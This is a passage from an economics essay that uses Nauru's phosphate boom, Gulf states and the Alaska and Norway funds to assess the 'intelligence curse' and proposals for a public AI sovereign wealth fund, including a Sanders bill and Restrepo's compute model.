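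The second boom provides better evidence because Nauru held a census in 2011, near the start of the boom, and another in 2021. The figures below come from Howes's comparison of the two and from *Nauru 2021 Population and Housing Census* (2023), an analysis by the Pacific Community, a regional development organisation.

| | 2011 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| People aged 15 and over in work | 47% | 64% |
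| Unemployment rate | 23% | 5% |
| Households living mainly on wages | 85% | 53% |
| Households living mainly on letting land or houses | 5% | 27% |
| Households living mainly on pensions | 0% | 7% |
| Children aged 7 to 12 attending school | 97.3% | 81.1% |
| Adult literacy | 96.5% | 89.6% |

The government spent its new rents on jobs and payments. The number of jobs in public administration almost doubled, and by 2019/20 the state employed 51 per cent of the Nauruan workforce, with the Regional Processing Centre employing another 15 per cent. Women gained most, with 74 per cent more jobs in 2021 than ten years earlier. In 2020–21 the government budgeted A$45 million for salaries and A$14 million to rent land and houses from Nauruans. The fall in households living mainly on wages is less certain than it appears in the table. The Pacific Community's own summary lists wages as a main source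 of income for 89.2 per cent of households in 2021, while Howes's figure is 53 per cent. The two are compatible only if many households named more than one main source.

Employment rose, but Howes found hardly any increase in education and health workers, even though the population grew by 17 per cent. In 2021 about 210 people worked in education and 220 in health, while mining, which was supposed to be dying out, still employed 307.

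These staffing figures come closest to what the intelligence curse predicts, but they have another possible explanation. Howes argues that any tiny country will struggle to provide good health care and education, however rich it is. Nauru depends on foreign specialists for medical posts that require advanced training, and it cannot recruit them as easily as it can add clerks. The government does give health substantial funding, about 11 per cent of its budget, which on the 2019/20 budget would be about A$2,300 for each resident. Nearly all children receive their vaccinations, and almost all births take place in hospital with a trained attendant. Recruitment difficulties are a weaker excuse for the lack of new teachers, because Nauru could have begun training them when the boom started.

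Schooling and literacy are probably better than the figures suggest. The 2011 census asked about literacy only among people who spoke Nauruan at home, while the 2021 census asked everyone about literacy in any language. Nauru also lowered the age for starting primary school from seven to six, which makes attendance hard to compare, though that change alone seems unlikely to explain a fall of 16 points. The 2021 count may also be wrong, since it found 1,402 children in primary school and a smaller census had found 1,787 two years earlier.

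A comparison within the 2021 census avoids most of these problems. Among people aged 15 to 24, 87.2 per cent could read and write, while the published totals imply about 90.5 per cent for everyone older. Most of the gap comes from young men, whose literacy rate was 82.8 per cent. The Pacific Community takes the lower rate among the young as a sign of falling standards, which is reasonable, but many of them started school while the state was insolvent or just recovering. Their results therefore reflect the collapse as well as any neglect during the boom.

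Life expectancy raises the same problem of timing. In 1960 Nauru's was the third highest in the Pacific, and above the average for today's upper-middle-income countries. *Life expectancy in the Pacific, and the case of Naoero* (Gudapati and Howes, 2026) reports that by 2023 it was the lowest in the Pacific by four years. The 2021 census put it at 63.9 years overall and 60.9 for men, although it was improving.

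Gudapati and Howes offer several explanations for Nauru's low life expectancy besides poor government. Incomes fell severely from the 1980s through the 2000s, more than one adult in five has diabetes, and some blame mining for the island's bad air. Nauruans also cannot freely move to a richer country, whereas people in the Cook Islands and Niue, who live longest, have unlimited access to New Zealand and its hospitals. In 2025 Nauru handed management of its health system to a company from the United Arab Emirates, and it is too early to judge the result. Low life expectancy shows that Nauruans did not gain good health from the rents, but it is poor evidence that the government stopped trying to provide it.

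The Nauruan evidence supports a narrower claim than Drago and Laine's. Nauru's government lived on rents but had to satisfy voters, and it shared the income in forms that people could see at once while doing much less to build human capital. A state living on rents collects little extra revenue when its citizens become better educated, so the incentive Drago and Laine describe may well have affected what Nauru spent money on, even if it did not reduce the total. Elections seem to have prevented outright neglect, though voters in a much larger country might have less influence over their representatives.

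Nauru, a democracy that did badly, is consistent with Drago and Laine's view that democracy is necessary for escape, because they do not call it sufficient. But no democracy could contradict that view, whether it does well, as Norway has, or badly. Only a generous autocracy could, and they have already set aside one candidate, Oman, as unstable.

### Sharing wealth without work

Qatar is a harder case for the intelligence curse. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, use it as a model of what full automation could bring. They founded Mechanize, which aims to automate all work, so they have an interest in the conclusion. Migrants make up about 94 per cent of Qatar's workforce, but only citizens can claim most welfare benefits. These include pensions of at least $5,700 a month and early retirement at 50. After full automation, AI systems and robots would take the place of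 the migrants, and all humans would be in the position of the citizens. They estimate that if American output and tax revenue rose tenfold, the United States could pay everyone aged 18 or over more than $150,000 a year.

Barnett and colleagues expect governments to share the money because governments already do. In rich countries, public social spending has grown from less than a tenth of GDP in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35 per cent. Much of it goes to people who cannot easily work, such as the elderly and the disabled. They also argue that the rich would have abolished progressive taxes long ago if they controlled politics.

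This is a good reply to the idea that governments support only people who bring in revenue, since they support pensioners, who mostly do not. It is a weaker reply to the fear that people will lose political power, because all the evidence comes from a period when states needed workers and taxpayers. Pensioners have always voted alongside millions of people whose work the economy needed, and nobody knows how much influence their votes would have if it no longer needed those workers.

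Qatar shows that a state can live on rents and still treat its citizens very well. But the migrants who do nearly all the work there have no right to most of the benefits, and who counts as a citizen is a political decision. Nauru made a similar distinction. In 2002 it had almost 1,000 residents born in Kiribati, many of them in families that had come for the mine. Most left after mining collapsed, and by 2011 only 194 remained. In a world of AI rents, people in countries without AI companies could be excluded in the same way, even if they had never migrated. Barnett and colleagues partly concede this, since they call the risk of destitution small only for citizens of high-income democracies.

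Kuwait's example suggests that living on rents can also harm the citizens themselves. Bryn Barnard, who taught art at an international school there for five years, describes this in *Kuwait*, an essay for the Institute of Current World Affairs on what the country can teach a world without work. Kuwait has three migrants for every citizen. Citizens receive free education and health care, housing grants and guaranteed government jobs, many of which involve little work. One official drew his salary for more than ten years without turning up.

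Barnard found his students creative but often unable to do simple practical tasks that servants had always done for them. Some paid tutors to write their essays. One teacher's impressions of one school are weak evidence on their own, but Kuwait also ranks near the bottom in international tests of writing, science and mathematics. Each year hundreds of Kuwaitis with state scholarships come home from foreign universities after a year or less. Barnard also gives counter-examples, including a successful television industry and a Kuwaiti who built a career in Hollywood film production without state support.

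Drago and Laine expect a state living on rents to stop paying for schools. Kuwait still pays for schools, scholarships and years of consultants' advice, but its students learn little, apparently because a comfortable life does not depend on learning. Kuwaiti families have lost the incentive to pursue education more than their government has lost the incentive to provide it.

Something similar may be happening on Nauru. The law requires children to stay at school until the end of the year in which they turn 18, but in 2021 more than half of 17-year-olds had already left. Not all had left for jobs, since two-fifths of young people were neither working nor studying. If families see little use in schooling, a government can keep its schools open and still end up with a population with few skills to sell, though this does little harm to incomes while the rents last.

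## How AI income differs from a phosphate deposit

Nauru's leaders could estimate when their rents would end because they knew roughly how much phosphate was in the ground. Drago and Laine argue that AI cannot run out in this way. If they are right, the best-known lesson of Nauru's history does not apply to AI income, and a government living on AI would have less reason than an oil state to diversify.

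### Depletion and competition

Income from a resource can fall sharply before the resource runs out. Nauru's export earnings dropped by about three-quarters in 1976, when the island still had more than twenty years of mining ahead of it. An AI company could lose much of its income in a similar way if a competitor released a model that did the same work at half the price. Its customers would have a reason to switch unless it lowered its own prices.

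If a rival undercuts an AI company, some customers might stay for reasons other than price, and a government that hosted both companies could tax the rival's gains instead. A government is at greater risk if it depends on a single AI company, or if the cheaper rival is foreign. If every seller has to cut prices, much of the benefit goes to customers, wherever they live.

A state living on AI would therefore have a reason to diversify, perhaps a more urgent one than Nauru had, because it could not predict when the income would fall. But competition does little to reduce Drago and Laine's main worry. In their scenario AI can do nearly all paid work, so a state that lost its technical lead would have no industry staffed by people to fall back on. If a rival country sold cheaper AI, employers would have even less reason to hire the state's workers.

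### Whether AI income is a rent

Phosphate earned Nauru a rent because nobody could make more of it. Companies can build more chips and data centres, so it is less clear that AI income is a rent. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo, who sits on an advisory council at the AI company Anthropic, models an economy in which AI can do any kind of work if it has enough computing power, or "compute", and in which compute keeps growing without limit.

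Some work in the model has to expand if the economy is to keep growing. Restrepo calls it bottleneck work and gives energy production and logistics as examples. The economy can grow without more of other work, such as hospitality or the arts. Compute grows and the number of people does not, so an economy that left any bottleneck entirely to people would eventually stall. AI therefore ends up doing every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. In the simplest version, where all work is a bottleneck, total output becomes

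Output = *A* × (*Q* + *H*)

In Restrepo's model, workers earn the value of the compute that their work saves. Labour's share of all income is *H* / (*Q* + *H*), where *Q* is the economy's compute and *H* is the compute it would take to replace all human workers. This share falls towards zero as *Q* grows, and most income eventually goes to the owners of compute. Restrepo shows that total wages would still be at least as high as before AGI, because workers could otherwise withdraw into a zone without AI and produce what they used to. He adds that this argument fails if AI competes with them for land, energy or other scarce inputs.

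Restrepo's figures suggest this outcome is some way off. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains would then have between 80,000 and 8 million times the capacity of all computers. If compute doubled every year, it would take 16 to 23 years to match the brains' capacity, and labour's share in the model would then be one half. The estimate is very rough, since AI may need much less compute than a brain for the same task.

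Restrepo does not call the income of compute owners a rent, and in a competitive market much of it might not be one. If a data centre earns just enough to cover its building and running costs and give investors an ordinary profit, none of that income is a rent, because nobody would build the next one for less. A rent arises when something stops competitors from building more, such as a shortage of electricity or advanced chips, a government licence, or a method only one company knows. The rent goes to whoever controls the scarce thing, which may be a chipmaker or a power company rather than the AI developer.

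AI developers do not seem to be collecting much rent yet. According to the British magazine Prospect, OpenAI and Anthropic are taking in tens of billions of dollars while spending hundreds of billions of their investors' money. Anthropic did announce a profit for the second quarter of 2026. Investors presumably expect rents later, or at least large profits.

More than half of the 1967 phosphate price was rent, and Nauru could have taken nearly all of that without making the mine unprofitable. If a government taxed the ordinary profit on data centres as heavily, it would soon have fewer data centres. Restrepo suggests treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing out the returns. But a tax on compute, unlike a tax on land, could reduce the supply. His model cannot show how large that effect would be, because it has compute growing regardless of what the owners earn.

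Under the intelligence curse, a state's incentive to invest in people weakens whenever machines replace workers as its main source of revenue, even if the machines' owners make only ordinary profits and not rents in the strict sense. Restrepo's result on wages softens this argument a little. If total wages hold up, so does the revenue from taxing them, and a state would probably still gain something from a more skilled population, though that gain would be a shrinking share of its budget.

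### Foreign owners and outside help

Nauruans owned the land above the phosphate. This did little for them while three other governments ran the mine, but it gave them a strong claim when they negotiated for independence. Most countries will have no comparable claim on AI, because they will buy it from foreign companies. They will be more like the Australian farmers who bought Nauru's phosphate. Those farmers benefited from cheap fertiliser, which did not replace their labour. A country that imports AGI could gain cheap services but lose much of its workers' bargaining power, with no windfall to save.

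Such a country could still buy shares in AI companies. Anyone who buys a broad range of American shares already has a good deal invested in AI, since eight technology and chip companies make up more than 40 per cent of the S&P 500, an index of the largest listed American firms. That figure comes from a Congressional Research Service report summarised in PYMNTS's *Congress Weighs Public Stake in AI’s Potential Wealth Boom*. But buying shares takes savings, and the countries with the least savings may need the income most. Britain's government has started a £500 million fund to invest in domestic AI companies, or about £7 for each resident.

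Nauru also had outside help. The Regional Processing Centre alone brought in about A$12,500 a year for each person in Nauru. The same amount per head for a country of 100 million would cost A$1.25 trillion a year. Australia could afford to support Nauru because Nauru is tiny and Australia's economy was healthy.

If AI displaced workers in most countries at once, the countries best able to pay others would be those that host AI companies or supply their chips and energy. They might buy things that only another state can grant, such as access to minerals or sites for data centres. A small country could live well on such payments, as Nauru does, but it would still depend on foreign income that its people did not work for. A large country without AI companies could expect much less per person. Countries that host AI companies could also claim part of those companies for the public.

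### Proposals for a public AI fund

In June 2026 the American senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give the public a 50 per cent stake in the country's large AI companies through a one-time tax, paid in shares into a sovereign wealth fund. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* lists the bill as S. 4825. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* explains that the tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million in receipts from AI, including data centres and advanced robotics. Companies with other businesses would have to split off the AI part.

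A commission of seven, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the public's shares and could try to block decisions that threatened jobs. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the fund could not sell its shares or bail out AI companies. Congress could spend 5 per cent of the fund's average market value each year. The article describes the bill as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress.

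President Donald Trump has nevertheless spoken warmly of the general idea. He told reporters that companies could give the public "pieces" of themselves, so that it "essentially becomes a partner". *Trump looks to secure government stake in US AI giants* (Hale, 2026) quotes his prediction that "It would make 'em rich". His administration had published no detailed plan by July. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had privately pitched a government stake to officials well before Sanders announced his bill. Altman has offered 5 per cent of OpenAI and suggested that Anthropic, Meta and Google do the same.

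The public seems to like the idea too. In a June 2026 survey cited in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026), about seven in ten Americans said the government should require AI companies to hand half of their stock to such a fund. Support may fall once people hear more about the costs.

The promised payments are small compared with the incomes that AI might replace. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, estimates that the fund could start by paying every American more than $1,000 a year. That would take about $350 billion, or 3 per cent of the almost $12 trillion that American workers earned in 2024. Sanders says the money would come from the companies' dividends. If private shareholders received the same dividend on their half, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion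 a year in total, and many of them make no profit. Altman's 5 per cent of the same companies would come to about $100 a person.

The payments could become much larger if AI replaced many workers and the companies' profits rose. This is the best argument for a public stake, because it would pay most when people most needed the money. Sanders relies more on fairness, arguing that companies built AI from humanity's collective knowledge, so the public should share in the wealth. That is a reasonable argument for taxing AI companies, but it does not explain why the public's share should be half. Ma (2026), in *AI needs its own sovereign fund*, also favours public funds, but wants governments to reinvest part of the proceeds in national capabilities as well as paying dividends.

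Critics worry that the tax would discourage investment. An essay from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, points out that AI is not a natural resource and that its value depends on continued innovation by private firms. Calling the tax "one-time" does not fully answer this concern, because the bill appears to cover new companies once they pass the $200 million threshold. Anyone backing a start-up would therefore expect to lose half of a successful investment. The damage would depend on how much of the companies' value came from rents. A much smaller stake would carry less risk.

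Another objection is that the government would have to regulate companies it partly owned. Tad DeHaven, of the libertarian Cato Institute, argues in Leddy's article that it could not do so neutrally. Prospect suggests that Altman may be offering his 5 per cent as insurance against regulation, and notes that Norway still licenses oil and gas projects in the Arctic. Sanders expects the public's votes to restrain the companies, but people who receive yearly payments from AI profits may not want to slow them down. The governments that ran both colonial Nauru and its mine had a severe form of this conflict of interest.

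### Alaska and Norway as models

Supporters of an AI fund often cite Alaska's and Norway's funds. The table compares these with Nauru's Trust and the fund Sanders proposes. Amounts are in US dollars except the Trust's, which are in Australian dollars and are based on an estimate of its peak value that is probably too high.

| Fund | Value | Value per person | Source of the money | Main holdings |
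|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nauru's Trust, about 1990 | A$1.3 billion | A$130,000 | Phosphate | Property, with some shares and loans |
| Alaska Permanent Fund, 2026 | $91 billion | about $120,000 | Oil and other minerals | Shares, bonds and property in many countries |
| Norway's fund, 2026 | over $2 trillion | over $390,000 | Oil and gas | Shares in thousands of companies worldwide |
| Sanders's proposed fund | $7 trillion | about $20,000 | A tax paid in shares | American AI companies |

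Sanders's fund would be the largest by far, but it would hold much less per person than the others. It would also have a weaker legal position, because AI companies or their shareholders could challenge the forced transfer of shares as unconstitutional. Norway and Alaska saved revenue from resources their governments already owned or controlled.

Like Nauru, Alaska began by spending its windfall. In 1969 it sold oil leases for $900 million, more than the state budget, and within a few years it was spending more per person than any other American state. In 1976 voters amended the constitution to put at least a quarter of mineral revenue into a fund whose principal the legislature cannot spend. A separate corporation invests the money, and four of its six trustees must come from outside government. Since 1982 the fund has paid residents a yearly dividend, recently about $1,000 to $2,000.

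In *From Oil Wells to Citizens' Wealth*, a Cato working paper, Kaznacheev (2026) argues that the dividend protects the fund because any politician who wants to divert the money has to persuade voters to give up a yearly payment. Nauru's experience gives this some support, since its parliament cut the contribution to the community's fund in 1978 but spared the landowners'. However, the landowners could not draw on their trust until 1995. With a yearly dividend, they would have learned much earlier from a missed payment that something was wrong.

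Alaska's dividend has been less secure. Since 2018 the state has moved about 5 per cent of the fund's value into its budget each year, and the legislature decides how much of that to pay out as dividends. After inflation, the 2025 dividend was the lowest in the programme's history. Norway's fund helps pay for public services and has lasted without an individual dividend, probably because Norway already had a trusted civil service and a free press to watch over it.

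### Design lessons from the Trust

Nauru's clearest lesson for an AI fund is that the government of the day should not control it alone. The Trust had a seat for a financial expert, but Cabinet could dismiss the expert. Under Sanders's bill, Congress would supply a bipartisan list of candidates, which is a better safeguard than Nauru had, but the rules for removing commissioners would matter just as much. Canada's national pension fund has stronger safeguards. An independent process selects its directors, and the federal government needs broad agreement from the provinces to change the fund's law. The provinces' role resembles that of the donors in Nauru's second fund, because the national government cannot dismiss them.

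Sanders wants a commission that would seek returns and also use its votes to protect the public, which is a political task. One body would find it hard to do both jobs, and it could excuse poor returns by pointing to its social aims. Each job would be easier to judge if an investment board managed the shares and a separate regulator, which owned none, protected the public.

Published accounts would help an AI fund, as they would have helped the Trust, whose losses stayed hidden for years. Unlike the Trust's buildings, listed shares have a public price every day, so outsiders could check most of the fund's valuation themselves. They would still need the fund to disclose how it voted, what it spent and how it valued unlisted companies.

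A spending limit also makes sense for AI income, though 5 per cent a year is fairly high. A fund that spends 5 per cent a year keeps its real value only if it earns at least 5 per cent above inflation. Kiribati now withdraws about 2.6 per cent. Sanders's fund could not sell shares, so in practice it could spend only its dividends, which might be far below the limit for years. Congress would then be under pressure to borrow to pay the $1,000 that voters expected.

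Nauru got around its own limits on withdrawals by borrowing. A government banned from selling its AI shares could do the same unless the law also barred it from pledging them as security. Even then, it could take on ordinary debt in the belief that the fund would cover it. The United States already runs a deficit, and a large fund might make further borrowing look safer than it is.

Nauru's experience is less relevant to the risk of holding shares in a single industry, because the Trust turned phosphate money into other kinds of assets and its troubles came from bad purchases, fraud and debt. A fund that held only AI shares would lose heavily if the industry disappointed investors. Shareholders bear such losses, and the public would own half the shares, though Sanders's office says the companies would bear the losses. The loss would be easier to absorb because many people would then still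 have their jobs.

A fund that holds shares in AI developers would have little to pay out, just when people needed it, if AI replaced many workers while competition kept the developers' profits low. The gains would then go to the businesses that use AI, to suppliers of scarce inputs or to foreign rivals. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) argues that policies robust to different economic scenarios would be especially valuable. A fund with shares across the whole economy, at home and abroad, would fit that advice better than one that could never sell its AI shares.
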